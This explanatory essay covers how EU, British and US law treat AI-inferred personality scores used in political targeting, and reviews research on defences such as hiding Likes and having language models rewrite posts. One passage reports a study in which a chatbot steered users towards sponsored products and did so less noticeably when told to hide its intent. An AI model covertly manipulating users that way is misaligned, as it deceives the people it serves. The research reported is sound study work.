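Suppose a campaign in an EU country copies the public posts of 200,000 voters, has a language model rate each voter's neuroticism, and shows frightening advertisements about crime to those who score high. The campaign needs no quiz, paid survey or access to data about anyone's friends, so it can avoid the false promises behind most of the Cambridge Analytica cases. Whether this is lawful depends mainly on where the voters live. EU law regulates the copying, the scoring and the advertising, while US federal law hardly regulates any of them.

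### A personality score is personal data

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, has applied since May 2018. It covers "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person", which includes public posts. In 2017 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, held that an examiner's comments on an exam script were the candidate's personal data. A neuroticism score is also personal data because it too is an assessment of a person, even if it is inaccurate and was generated by a program.

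The GDPR defines profiling as automated processing that uses personal data "to evaluate certain personal aspects" of someone. Its examples include health, interests, reliability and behaviour. The list omits personality but isn't exhaustive, and scoring someone's neuroticism plainly fits the definition. Profiling is legal if it follows the rules for all personal data and a few specific to profiling.

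The campaign could not avoid the GDPR by hiring an American consultancy, because the regulation also applies to foreign companies that monitor the behaviour of people in the EU. But it does not apply to purely personal activities, so it probably does not cover a man who pastes his former girlfriend's posts into a chatbot out of curiosity.

### Which legal ground could the campaign use?

Anyone who processes personal data needs one of six legal grounds, and only three are likely to suit a commercial or political profiler: the person has consented, the processing is necessary for a contract with them, or it is necessary for the profiler's "legitimate interests" and the person's own interests and rights do not outweigh those.

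The campaign has neither consent nor a contract, so it would have to rely on its legitimate interest in winning votes. The CJEU examined all three grounds in July 2023, after Germany's competition authority objected to how Meta combined Facebook data with data from other sites and apps. The Court held that a contract justifies only processing that the service cannot do without, and doubted that personalised advertising qualifies. It accepted that advertising can be a legitimate interest, but thought that users of a free social network do not reasonably expect the operator to personalise advertisements without their consent. Consent can be valid even when the company dominates the market, provided people can refuse and still use an equivalent service, for an appropriate fee if necessary.

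Barczentewicz cautions in *The CJEU's Decision in Meta's Competition Case Part 2* that the ruling did not definitively settle whether Meta can rely on legitimate interest or consent. This caution is fair because the Court left the final assessment to the German judges. But the campaign is in a weaker position than Meta, because Facebook's users at least chose to deal with Facebook.

The campaign's scoring is also difficult to justify whether or not it works. If the scores help the campaign sway anxious people, the intrusion is serious and weighs against it. If they make almost no difference, as most of the evidence suggests, it is hard to argue that scoring 200,000 people is necessary.

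### When does a score become special category data?

The GDPR prohibits processing special category data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. The categories are racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone, health, sex life and sexual orientation. They do not include any Big Five trait, so a score for extraversion is ordinary personal data, even if the person considers it more private than her union membership.

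A score can still fall under the prohibition if it reveals something on the list. Lithuania required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published much of each declaration online, including their partner's name. In *Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022), the CJEU observed that such names could reveal someone's sexual orientation, and that combining the published data gave a particularly detailed picture of their private life. It held that the special categories include data that reveal sensitive facts indirectly, "following an intellectual operation involving deduction or cross-referencing" (quoted in Wyrick Robbins' *Special Category Edition*). Inside Privacy's *Special Category Data by Inference* notes that the same reasoning applies to political views, religion and health.

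Baker McKenzie's *Sensitive Data Under the CJEU's Spotlight* concludes from this and later rulings that "the mere possibility" of inferring a protected characteristic is enough. Taken literally, that would make almost every digital footprint special category data, because a model can extract some information about politics or sexual orientation from nearly anything. A narrower reading seems more workable, since one Like for *Desperate Housewives* barely changes the odds that someone is gay, whereas a partner's name usually settles the question. But once a company has combined a man's Likes to label him as gay, the label is clearly covered. Under the Meta ruling, it doesn't matter whether such information is correct or whether the company was looking for it, so straight men whom a model wrongly labels as gay have the same protection as gay men.

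Neuroticism is a harder case than extraversion because health includes mental health. Getting stressed easily is not an illness, but people who score high on neuroticism are more likely to suffer from anxiety and depression. The campaign could argue that the GDPR protects data "concerning" health, which sounds narrower than data "revealing" political opinions. According to Wiggin, the Court considered this difference in wording in the Lithuanian case but still chose the broad interpretation. In 2024 the Court went further and held that an online order for non-prescription medicines is health data even if the customer may be buying them for someone else. None of these cases involved a personality score, so whether a neuroticism score counts as health data remains arguable. The campaign would have little room to argue that it wasn't using health data if it named its audience "probably depressed".

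The posts cause the campaign more legal trouble than the scores. Among 200,000 voters, many will have written about an illness, their faith or the party they support. The Court held in the Meta case that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together without separating them, the prohibition applies to the whole set.

The law makes an exception for data that people have "manifestly made public". The Court interpreted it strictly, so a Like counts only if the user knowingly chose settings that showed it to an unlimited audience. Some public posts would meet that test, but a woman who writes publicly about her insomnia has not published a program's conclusions about her mental health. In 2024 the Court decided a similar point in a case brought by the privacy campaigner Max Schrems, who had mentioned his sexual orientation at a public event. It held that his remark did not allow Meta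 to personalise advertisements using other data about his orientation gathered from outside websites and apps.

### What can a voter do about her score?

The campaign has to tell each voter what it is doing. An organisation that obtains someone's data from another source must tell that person who it is, why it wants the data and where it got them, including whether the source was public. It must do this within a month, or sooner if it contacts the person before then. It can skip the individual notices if they would take disproportionate effort, but this exception is meant mainly for research and archives. A campaign about to send these people advertisements would struggle to use it.

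A voter can also ask the campaign for a copy of her data, which should include her neuroticism score. The campaign normally has a month to reply. The separate right to move data from one service to another is less useful, because it covers only data she "provided", not inferences such as the score.

A social media user profiled by a political campaign can object under the GDPR. If the campaign is using her data for direct marketing, it must then stop, and she need not give a reason. The GDPR does not define direct marketing, but Britain's regulator treats political messages as a form of it. If a court disagreed with the regulator, she would have to explain what about her situation makes the profiling objectionable, and the campaign could continue if it had compelling grounds.

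Correcting the score is harder. The GDPR requires data to be accurate for their purpose and lets people have inaccurate data corrected. At the accuracy Peters and Matz found for GPT-4, the scores would put about 80,000 of the 200,000 voters on the wrong side of the average. But if one of them sent the campaign a questionnaire showing she was unusually calm, the campaign could reply that it had only estimated how calm people who write like her tend to be.

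The GDPR's strictest rule on profiling gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and specific laws. Such a decision can rest on inferred data, such as a credit score. In *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen*, the CJEU held in December 2023 that a German credit agency made an automated decision when it calculated a person's score, if the lender relied heavily on it. The same would presumably apply to a firm that sells conscientiousness scores to employers who reject the low scorers. Choosing which advertisement a voter sees is unlikely to have a significant enough effect for the rule to apply.

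### A right to reasonable inferences

Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, then both at the University of Oxford, argued in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019) that European law protects inferred data less well than data people have supplied. People can find out what a company has concluded about them but can seldom challenge how it reached the conclusion. Wachter and Mittelstadt proposed a new right for "high-risk" inferences, meaning those that invade privacy or damage someone's reputation, or that are hard to verify but affect important decisions. Before drawing one, a company would have to explain:

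1. why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference,
2. why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the intended purpose, and
3. whether the data and the method are accurate and statistically reliable.

The person could contest an unreasonable inference afterwards. In the neuroticism example, the campaign would have to defend using grieving or anxious posts to choose who sees frightening messages, and admit that its model is wrong about two voters in five.

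One objection is that people disagree about what is reasonable. An insurer might think it fair to use any data that predict claims, while its customers might think their posts are none of its business. Courts often apply such vague standards, but companies would wait years to learn the limits.

Requiring accuracy could also backfire. The easiest way to make a model more reliable is to collect more data, and an accurate guess about a gay man's sexual orientation may be more dangerous to him than a poor one. Wachter and Mittelstadt's first two conditions partly answer this, because they would let a court reject an inference that is accurate but unacceptable. The proposal also conflicts with companies' interest in keeping their methods secret, and Wachter and Mittelstadt acknowledge that courts would have to weigh that interest.

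The case for the new right has weakened in some areas since 2019. The CJEU has extended the special categories to many inferences, and in February 2025 it held that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how an automated decision about them was made. Neither development helps someone much if their wrong or unwelcome personality score triggers no important decision, so the gap that Wachter and Mittelstadt identified remains for most psychometric profiling.

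### Limits on targeting

Since February 2024, the Digital Services Act has required nearly all online platforms in the EU to show who paid for each advertisement and the main reasons the user is seeing it. Even with the user's consent, platforms must not use profiling to advertise to anyone they are reasonably certain is a minor, or show anyone an advertisement based on profiling with special category data.

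These rules would probably not stop the campaign. Neuroticism may not be special category data, and the duties fall on the platform. If the campaign uploads the email addresses of its high scorers and asks the platform to show them an advertisement, the platform receives the addresses but not the scores.

The EU's regulation on political advertising does stop it. Since 10 October 2025, anyone who uses personal data to target online political advertisements has had to meet three conditions:

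1. They collected the data from the person concerned.
2. That person explicitly consented to the use of the data for political advertising, separately from any other consent.
3. The targeting does not involve profiling with special category data.

The campaign took its data from social media without asking anyone, so it fails the first two conditions whatever a court decides about neuroticism. In 2019 Matz, Appel and Kosinski suggested in LSE Business Review that governments might ban psychological targeting in political campaigns, or that people should have to opt in before anyone used their data for a given purpose. The regulation comes close to the second suggestion. A campaign could still lawfully invite supporters to take a personality test and, with their explicit consent, tailor advertisements to the results. The targeting rules apply only online, so only the GDPR would cover a canvasser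 who used neuroticism scores when going door to door.

Google and Meta responded by withdrawing from political advertising in the EU before the rules took effect. Google complained that the definition of a political advertisement was too broad to apply reliably, and Meta cited operational difficulties and legal uncertainty. Meta's withdrawal also covers advertisements about social issues, which affects charities that campaign on subjects such as migration or the climate.

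The companies say they withdrew because of the law. The law's defenders reply that the companies chose to leave, since the law still allows properly labelled political advertisements that do not use personal data. Both accounts are partly right, because the law did not require a withdrawal but did make a small line of business more expensive and risky.

It is harder to say who gained. A new party or small charity has lost a cheap way to reach people who don't already follow it, while a famous politician can still reach millions for free. But rich campaigns have also lost a way to spend their money. Paid influence can also continue in less visible forms. TikTok already prohibited political advertising when, according to Goanta and Iamnitchi, it carried paid political content from Romania's 2024 election. The withdrawal probably changed little for psychological targeting, since there was little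 evidence that such targeting won votes.

### The AI Act's bans

The EU's AI Act bans some uses of artificial intelligence outright. The bans took effect in February 2025, and several concern personality or manipulation:

| Banned practice | Main condition | Would it cover the campaign? |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulative or deceptive techniques | They seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm | Probably not |
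| Exploiting vulnerabilities | The vulnerability comes from age, disability or a social or economic situation | Not for neuroticism alone |
| Social scoring from behaviour or from known, inferred or predicted personality characteristics | The score leads to bad treatment that is unjustified, disproportionate or in an unrelated setting | Probably not |
| Predicting that someone will commit a crime | The prediction rests solely on profiling or personality traits | No |

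The ban on manipulation is narrower than Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's complaint about hidden influence, because it requires significant harm or a reasonable likelihood of it. It would be hard to show that one advertisement about crime harmed a voter that much. The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities also leaves out personality traits, which psychological targeting is supposed to exploit. An online casino that used AI to pursue compulsive gamblers might still break this second ban if it singled out people who were deep in debt.

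The ban on social scoring is the only one of these that explicitly mentions inferred personality. A landlord would probably break it by rejecting tenants because a program had rated them unreliable based on their holiday posts. The ban on predicting crime would prevent the police from putting a man on a watch list only because a model had scored him as impulsive and disagreeable. They could still use software to support a human assessment based on verifiable facts linked to a crime. Another ban covers using biometric data, such as faces, to infer a person's sexual orientation or political opinions, as Kosinski and Wang tried to do with photographs from a dating site.

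The Act also classes as high-risk those systems intended to influence how people vote, which brings duties such as risk management and human oversight. It exempts tools that only help with a campaign's administration or logistics. A program that writes a different message for each voter would count as high-risk, and one that scores voters' personalities probably would too. But these duties are not yet in force. SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports a May 2026 deal that moves their start date for this group of systems from August 2026 to December 2027.

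### The digital omnibus

The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR on 19 November 2025 in a package called the digital omnibus. A leaked draft would have limited most special categories to data that reveal sensitive facts directly, which would have undone much of the Lithuanian ruling. The Commission dropped that idea but still proposed a narrower definition of personal data. White explains in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that data would not necessarily have been personal just because someone could use them to identify a person. A company that scored pseudonymous Reddit users might then have argued that the GDPR did not apply to it because it could not identify them.

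The member states rejected the new definition. Their position, announced on 21 October in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), keeps the existing one. But it would allow companies to train AI models on some sensitive data, subject to safeguards. In *AI* (2026), the privacy group noyb attacked this as "digital expropriation". The change would make it easier to build models that can profile people, but anyone who used one to score a particular voter would still need a legal ground.

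None of this is law yet. The European Parliament has to agree on its own position before final negotiations can begin, and its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments on privacy, according to noyb's *Ranking* (2026). In early December 2026, the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv reported in *Digital Omnibus* that the Parliament's talks had paused because its largest group was divided.

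### Britain and the United States

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU. People can still object to profiling under the section of the British version titled *Right to object and automated individual decision-making*. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed that version's rules to let companies make more automated decisions, as long as people can contest the result and ask for a human to review it. The stricter rule now mainly protects special category data.

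British law gives political parties more freedom than other profilers. A registered party may process people's political opinions for campaigning without their consent, unless this is likely to cause substantial damage or distress, but it must stop if the person asks in writing. The exception does not cover health data, and the party would still have to show that secretly scoring voters' neuroticism was fair. But Britain has no equivalent of the EU's rule on consent for political targeting, and only requires online political advertisements to show who is behind them.

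California's privacy law, in force since 2020, is more explicit than the GDPR about personality. Its definition of personal information includes inferences used to create a profile of someone's "psychological trends", attitudes, intelligence and other characteristics. In 2022 the state's attorney general advised that companies must disclose such inferences to people who ask, even when the inferences come from public information, but don't have to reveal their algorithms.

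A Californian's rights are nevertheless weaker than a European's. A company needs no legal ground to score her, and it may sell the result unless she opts out. Her right to have data deleted covers only what the company collected from her, so it may keep what it inferred. The law also applies only to businesses that are fairly large or trade heavily in data. Most political campaigns are not businesses, so she could demand her score from a large data broker but not from the campaign that bought it.

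About twenty other states have general privacy laws, but Congress has not passed one. Federal privacy laws apply only to particular settings. The Fair Credit Reporting Act, for example, covers reports on someone's "character" or "personal characteristics" when a company supplies them for decisions about credit, insurance or jobs. A firm that sold personality scores to employers might therefore have to let applicants see and dispute them, but the act would not cover the same scores sold to a political campaign.

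The outcome for the imaginary campaign would be roughly as follows:

| | EU | Britain | California | US federal law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it need a legal ground to score a voter? | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Can she see her score? | Yes | Yes | Only if a business covered by the law holds it | No general right |
| Can she stop the campaign from using it? | Yes, in most cases | Yes | No | No |
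| Can it use the score to target her online? | No | Only if the scoring was lawful | Yes | Yes |

The First Amendment limits how far Congress could copy the European rules. The Supreme Court held in 2011, in a case about companies that sold data on doctors' prescriptions, that creating and sharing information can count as speech. The Constitution protects political speech most strongly, so a federal ban on scoring voters or tailoring messages to them would face a serious challenge in court.

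## What protects a person from being profiled?

An American voter could not make the imaginary campaign stop using her neuroticism score, and a European voter could object only if she found out about it. Either might prefer to keep anyone from calculating the score, or at least to notice when someone uses it on her. Researchers have tested ways to do both, but mostly against one model at a time, and people seldom know which model someone is using on them.

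### Hiding a few Likes

Chen, Fraiberger and colleagues (2016), in *Enhancing Transparency and Control when Drawing Data-Driven Inferences about Individuals*, calculated how many Likes a person would have to hide to change what a model infers about them. They call hiding a Like "cloaking", and the model treats a cloaked Like as if the person had never clicked it.

The earlier example with five Facebook users shows how it works. Suppose a company advertises to everyone whose estimated openness is above 36. Ana Likes Salvador Dalí, which adds 6.1 points to her estimate (7.7 × 0.788), and meditation, which adds 4.7 (7.7 × 0.615). The method hides the Like with the largest effect, checks the new estimate, and repeats until the estimate falls below the cut-off. Ana only has to hide Dalí:

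| Likes the company can use | Estimate from the original formula | Estimate from a new formula |
|---|---|---|
| Dalí and meditation | 41.9 | 42.1 |
| Meditation only | 35.8 | 39.1 |
| Dalí only | 37.2 | 34.1 |

The last column uses an invented formula in which a Like for Dalí adds 3 points and a Like for meditation adds 8. If the company switches to this formula, Ana is back in the audience even though she is still hiding the same Like. She would now have to hide her meditation Like instead, but nobody has told her that.

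Chen and colleagues applied the method to 164,883 American users of myPersonality, using a copy of the 2013 model. They assumed that an advertiser would target the tenth of users who scored highest on each trait. To leave that audience, those users had to hide seven or eight Likes on average, or 2 to 3 percent of their total. The average was about four for extraversion and about nine for neuroticism.

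With a different kind of model, called naive Bayes, the average number of Likes a user had to hide rose to about 50, and for neuroticism it rose to 125. Naive Bayes treats every Like as independent evidence, so if someone Likes five pages about the same band, it counts the band five times, and hiding one page leaves the other four as evidence. The model was slightly less accurate, but a company that wanted to defeat cloaking, as hiding Likes in this way is called, might accept that.

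Cloaking, or hiding Likes from the model, also takes more effort for people the model has classified correctly. A straight man wrongly placed in the gay audience needed to hide about three Likes to leave it, while a gay man needed to hide about eleven. Either man may end up just below the cut-off, where a company could reach him again by advertising to a slightly larger group.

New Likes can undo the protection a person gains by hiding old ones, even if the model stays the same. In *The Impact of Cloaking Digital Footprints on User Privacy and Personalization*, Goethals, Matz and colleagues (2023) set aside a random half of each person's Likes, hid some of the rest to change the model's prediction, and then restored the missing half as if it were new. One user, called John, escaped a Republican audience by hiding two of his 88 Likes, "Conservative" and the fast-food chain Chick-fil-A. After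 87 more Likes were added, including one for Sarah Palin, the model put him back. Of the people who had hidden enough Likes to escape an audience of men, only 21.5 percent were still outside it once their Likes had doubled.

Hiding whole topics worked for longer than hiding individual Likes. Goethals and colleagues sorted the pages into 50 topics and hid every page that shared a topic with one of the original hidden Likes, including pages the person Liked later. John's hidden topics were right-wing politics and Christianity. Of the people escaping the male audience, 86.6 percent stayed out. The company could still use 149 of John's 175 Likes, and in most cases its estimates of people's Big Five traits became only a little less accurate. The researchers consider this an advantage because people may want recommendations that suit their personality, but it also means that hiding political Likes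 does little to conceal personality traits such as neuroticism.

Users can remove Likes from their profiles, but only the company profiling them knows which Likes matter to its model. Cloaking therefore needs that company's cooperation, and it would not have protected users from GSR, which built its own model.

A person might add misleading data to make profiling less accurate. For example, when people use an AI agent to search the web, an eavesdropper on the network can infer things about them from the agent's traffic. *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (2025) tested adding decoy requests to that traffic. The decoys reduced the accuracy of guesses about occupation by 24 percent, but of guesses about psychological traits by only 4 percent.

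### Rewriting posts

Researchers often delete names and places from datasets before publishing them, but GPT-4 guessed Melbourne from the comment about a "hook turn", which contained neither. *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses the attacker's method as a defence. One language model guesses facts about the writer and explains which clues it used. Another rewrites the text to remove those clues, and the first guesses again. In the Melbourne example, the second model might replace "hook turn" with "junction".

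A test of the rewriting method used 426 Reddit profiles. GPT-4 correctly guessed 86.7 percent of the labelled attributes from the original comments and 66.3 percent after a commercial Microsoft tool had masked names, places and similar details. After five rounds of rewriting, it correctly guessed 41.6 percent. The method hid precise facts better than broad ones. After three rounds, GPT-4 could name the writer's city in 1.3 percent of cases but the country in 46 percent. GPT-4 could also fall back on stereotypes, such as guessing that someone who writes about lipstick is a woman.

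Each round of rewriting also loses some of the writer's meaning. Fifty volunteers rated how well the rewritten texts kept their meaning, and the score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.79 after one round to 0.67 after three. The Microsoft tool scored 0.47 because it leaves gaps in the sentences.

Rewriting a post with GPT-4 to hide personal clues means sending the original text to OpenAI. In *GRASP*, Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh (2026) trained a small model that does the whole job on the user's own computer. When they rewarded it for rewrites that left an attacking model uncertain about the writer, it produced nearly empty texts. When the reward only penalised correct guesses, it disguised clues just well enough to mislead the attacker used in training, and a stronger attacker recovered them. The researchers changed the reward to prevent both problems, but a public post may stay online for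 years, and later models may recover clues that today's models miss.

They compared several methods on 723 artificial comments, with another language model scoring how much of the meaning survived:

| Method | Attributes guessed correctly | Meaning kept (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 62.0% | 1.00 |
| Microsoft's masking tool | 61.0% | 0.94 |
| Repeated rewriting by Claude Haiku 4.5 | 36.5% | 0.76 |
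| SEAL, an earlier model for home computers | 26.2% | 0.60 |
| GRASP, best balance | 26.0% | 0.61 |
| GRASP, most private | 19.5% | 0.42 |

On a harder set of comments, where the clues lay in the context, the attacker still correctly guessed a third of the attributes under GRASP's most private setting. The score for preserving meaning fell to 0.36, a loss that might leave a writer with little reason to post.

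GRASP was also tuned to only eight attributes, such as age, occupation and income. Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh warn that its performance on others, such as health or political views, is unknown. Its performance on personality is also unknown. A personality trait may be harder to hide than a person's city, because an estimate of neuroticism can depend on small habits of wording across hundreds of posts rather than a single clue that could be deleted.

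Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs*, agree that rewriting alone is not enough, since a model can still draw inferences from what remains. They combine it with changes designed to make the model refuse to answer, which cut the accuracy of those inferences from about 50 percent to below 5 percent on models that anyone can download. They report that the protection carries over between models. But a refusal leaves the remaining clues in the post, so a profiler can still use them by finding a model that will answer or by reading the post.

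People do much worse without such tools. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) showed short texts to 240 Americans and asked which facts a language model could infer from them. Their answers were little better than chance. When they were told the answer and asked to rewrite the text to hide it, they succeeded only 28 percent of the time, less often than ChatGPT. Most paraphrased, which worked least well because the clue usually survives in other words. Making the text vaguer or more ambiguous worked better. About three-quarters of the participants had at least a four-year degree, so the general public might do worse still.

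### Learning to recognise a targeted message

People who can't avoid being profiled may still be able to notice when an advertiser uses their profile. In *Boosting people's ability to detect microtargeted advertising*, Lorenz-Spreen, Geers and colleagues (2021) showed 284 British women ten of the cosmetics advertisements from the 2017 Facebook study, five aimed at extraverts and five at introverts, and asked whether each was aimed at someone with their personality. Women who had first taken a short extraversion questionnaire and seen their result were right 90 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent for those who had taken an unrelated questionnaire.

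A second experiment, with 544 people, tested which part of the training mattered. Answering the extraversion questions without seeing a result raised accuracy to 83 percent. Reading a description of extraversion had no clear effect, with 72 percent correct compared with 70 percent for an unrelated description. People apparently need to think about where they stand on the trait, so platforms' general explanations of how targeting works may not help much.

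The task was much easier than spotting targeted advertisements in real life. The researchers told participants that every advertisement was aimed at a personality type, and slogans such as "Love the spotlight" make the type fairly obvious. On an ordinary news feed, a person would have to pick out the tailored messages from many untailored ones, without knowing which trait to think about. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues also did not test whether recognizing a targeted advertisement makes it less persuasive.

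The evidence on warnings suggests that it may not. In the three studies in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, people in Britain rated political advertisements on a five-point scale. A pop-up told them that some of these were probably written to appeal to them:

| Participants | Not matched to personality | Matched, with warning | Matched, no warning |
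|---|---|---|---|
| 666 | 2.47 | 2.66 | 2.68 |
| 432 | 2.59 | 2.71 | 2.74 |
| 669 | 2.65 | 2.76 | 2.84 |

The warning removed hardly any of the advantage in the first study, and less than half of it even in the third. Some participants may have taken the warning as a recommendation. They also knew that the researchers had learned their personality from questionnaires they had chosen to answer. They might have been more bothered by a warning that a company had inferred it secretly. The researchers suggest combining warnings with training, but nobody has yet shown that this would work better.

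Many people also fail to notice influence even when it is labelled. In an experiment in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), a chatbot steered people towards sponsored products, and about 18 percent of them reported noticing any bias. An explicit warning and prominent "Sponsored" labels raised this share only to about 35 percent. It fell to 9.5 percent when the researchers told the chatbot to hide its intentions.

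### Software that looks for targeting

A program could alert users when a message suits their personality suspiciously well, instead of leaving them to notice it themselves. Simchon, Sutton and colleagues (2023) tried to lay the groundwork for such a program in *Online reading habits can reveal personality traits*. They trained a model on the comments and questionnaires of 1,105 Reddit users and used it to estimate the personalities of 10,050 others. They then trained a second model to predict those estimates from stories these users had read and commented on favourably.

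The second model's predictions correlated with the estimates at 0.13, and with real questionnaire scores at only 0.05. By the formula used earlier, a correlation of 0.05 puts about 52 percent of people on the correct side of the average. Simchon and colleagues argue that small effects can matter at scale, but an alert has to be correct for the individual reader, and most people would soon ignore one this inaccurate. The tool would also have to profile its user's personality before it could warn her.

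*Vigil* (Kang, Noels and De Bie, 2026) describes a browser extension that highlights wording likely to trigger cognitive biases and offers a plainer version. It can run without sending anything to a server. It would flag a frightening advertisement about crime whether the campaign had sent it only to anxious voters or to everyone. *PriveShield* (2025) describes an extension that keeps a person's visits to different websites in separate profiles, so that visiting a shoe shop's site does not lead to its advertisements appearing on other sites. It stopped about 91 percent of such advertisements in a small test, but it does not cover what people post or Like.

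### What the settings leave untouched

In 2014 Facebook introduced a "Why am I seeing this ad?" button. Users can also hide categories of information from advertisers in their "ad preferences". Chen and colleagues call this partial transparency, because it does not reveal which data led to the advertisement. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues add that the explanations are superficial and that people have to look for them.

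Facebook went further in 2022 by removing advertising categories related to health, race, politics, religion and sexual orientation. An investigation by the news organisation The Markup, cited by Goethals and colleagues, found that Facebook had removed "Hispanic Culture" but kept "Spanish Language". Facebook later removed more categories. A model can still find the same people through pages that look unrelated, because these controls affect the labels an advertiser can choose and do not delete the Likes or any model that uses them.

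Chatbots' privacy controls have similar gaps. A ChatGPT user can turn off personalised advertising and check a summary of the chatbot's memories, but that summary may be incomplete. Yildirim points out that something a user said when asking for health advice could later affect the chatbot's financial advice. Privacy researcher Lorrie Cranor told Yildirim that people without a special licence, such as one through an employer, should assume that the company trains its models on whatever they type. Wang and colleagues cite a survey in which few people used chatbots' privacy controls, and many misunderstood what opting out of training or deleting their data would do. Deleting data also doesn't remove copies that others have already made.

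### Should people have to protect themselves?

People can use individual defences without waiting for a court, and some defences don't require a platform's permission. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues note that a personality checklist could be printed on a flyer and would keep working when a company changed its website. Individual defences also leave people free to choose. Goethals and colleagues object to banning sensitive inferences for everyone, because some gay users are happy to be known as gay and would enjoy advertisements for drag shows.

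The objection is that protection becomes a chore for the people being profiled. The average person in PANDORA, the Reddit dataset, had written about 1,700 comments. GRASP takes about 14 seconds per round, so running five rounds on each comment would take about 33 hours of computer time. With GPT-4, it would cost about $300 at the highest price Staab and colleagues give. The user would still have to check that each rewritten comment said what she meant and replace the original.

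Rewriting a single risky post, such as an employee's anonymous complaint about her company, is worth the trouble, though it doesn't guarantee protection. The case for leaving individuals to protect themselves from routine profiling is weak, because it assumes that they can tell what they are giving away, and the participants in Wang and colleagues' study could not. A platform could spare them the work by excluding sensitive topics from its models by default and letting users switch them back on if they want related content, such as drag shows. But the platform earns money from those inferences, so it has little reason to do this unless a law requires it.
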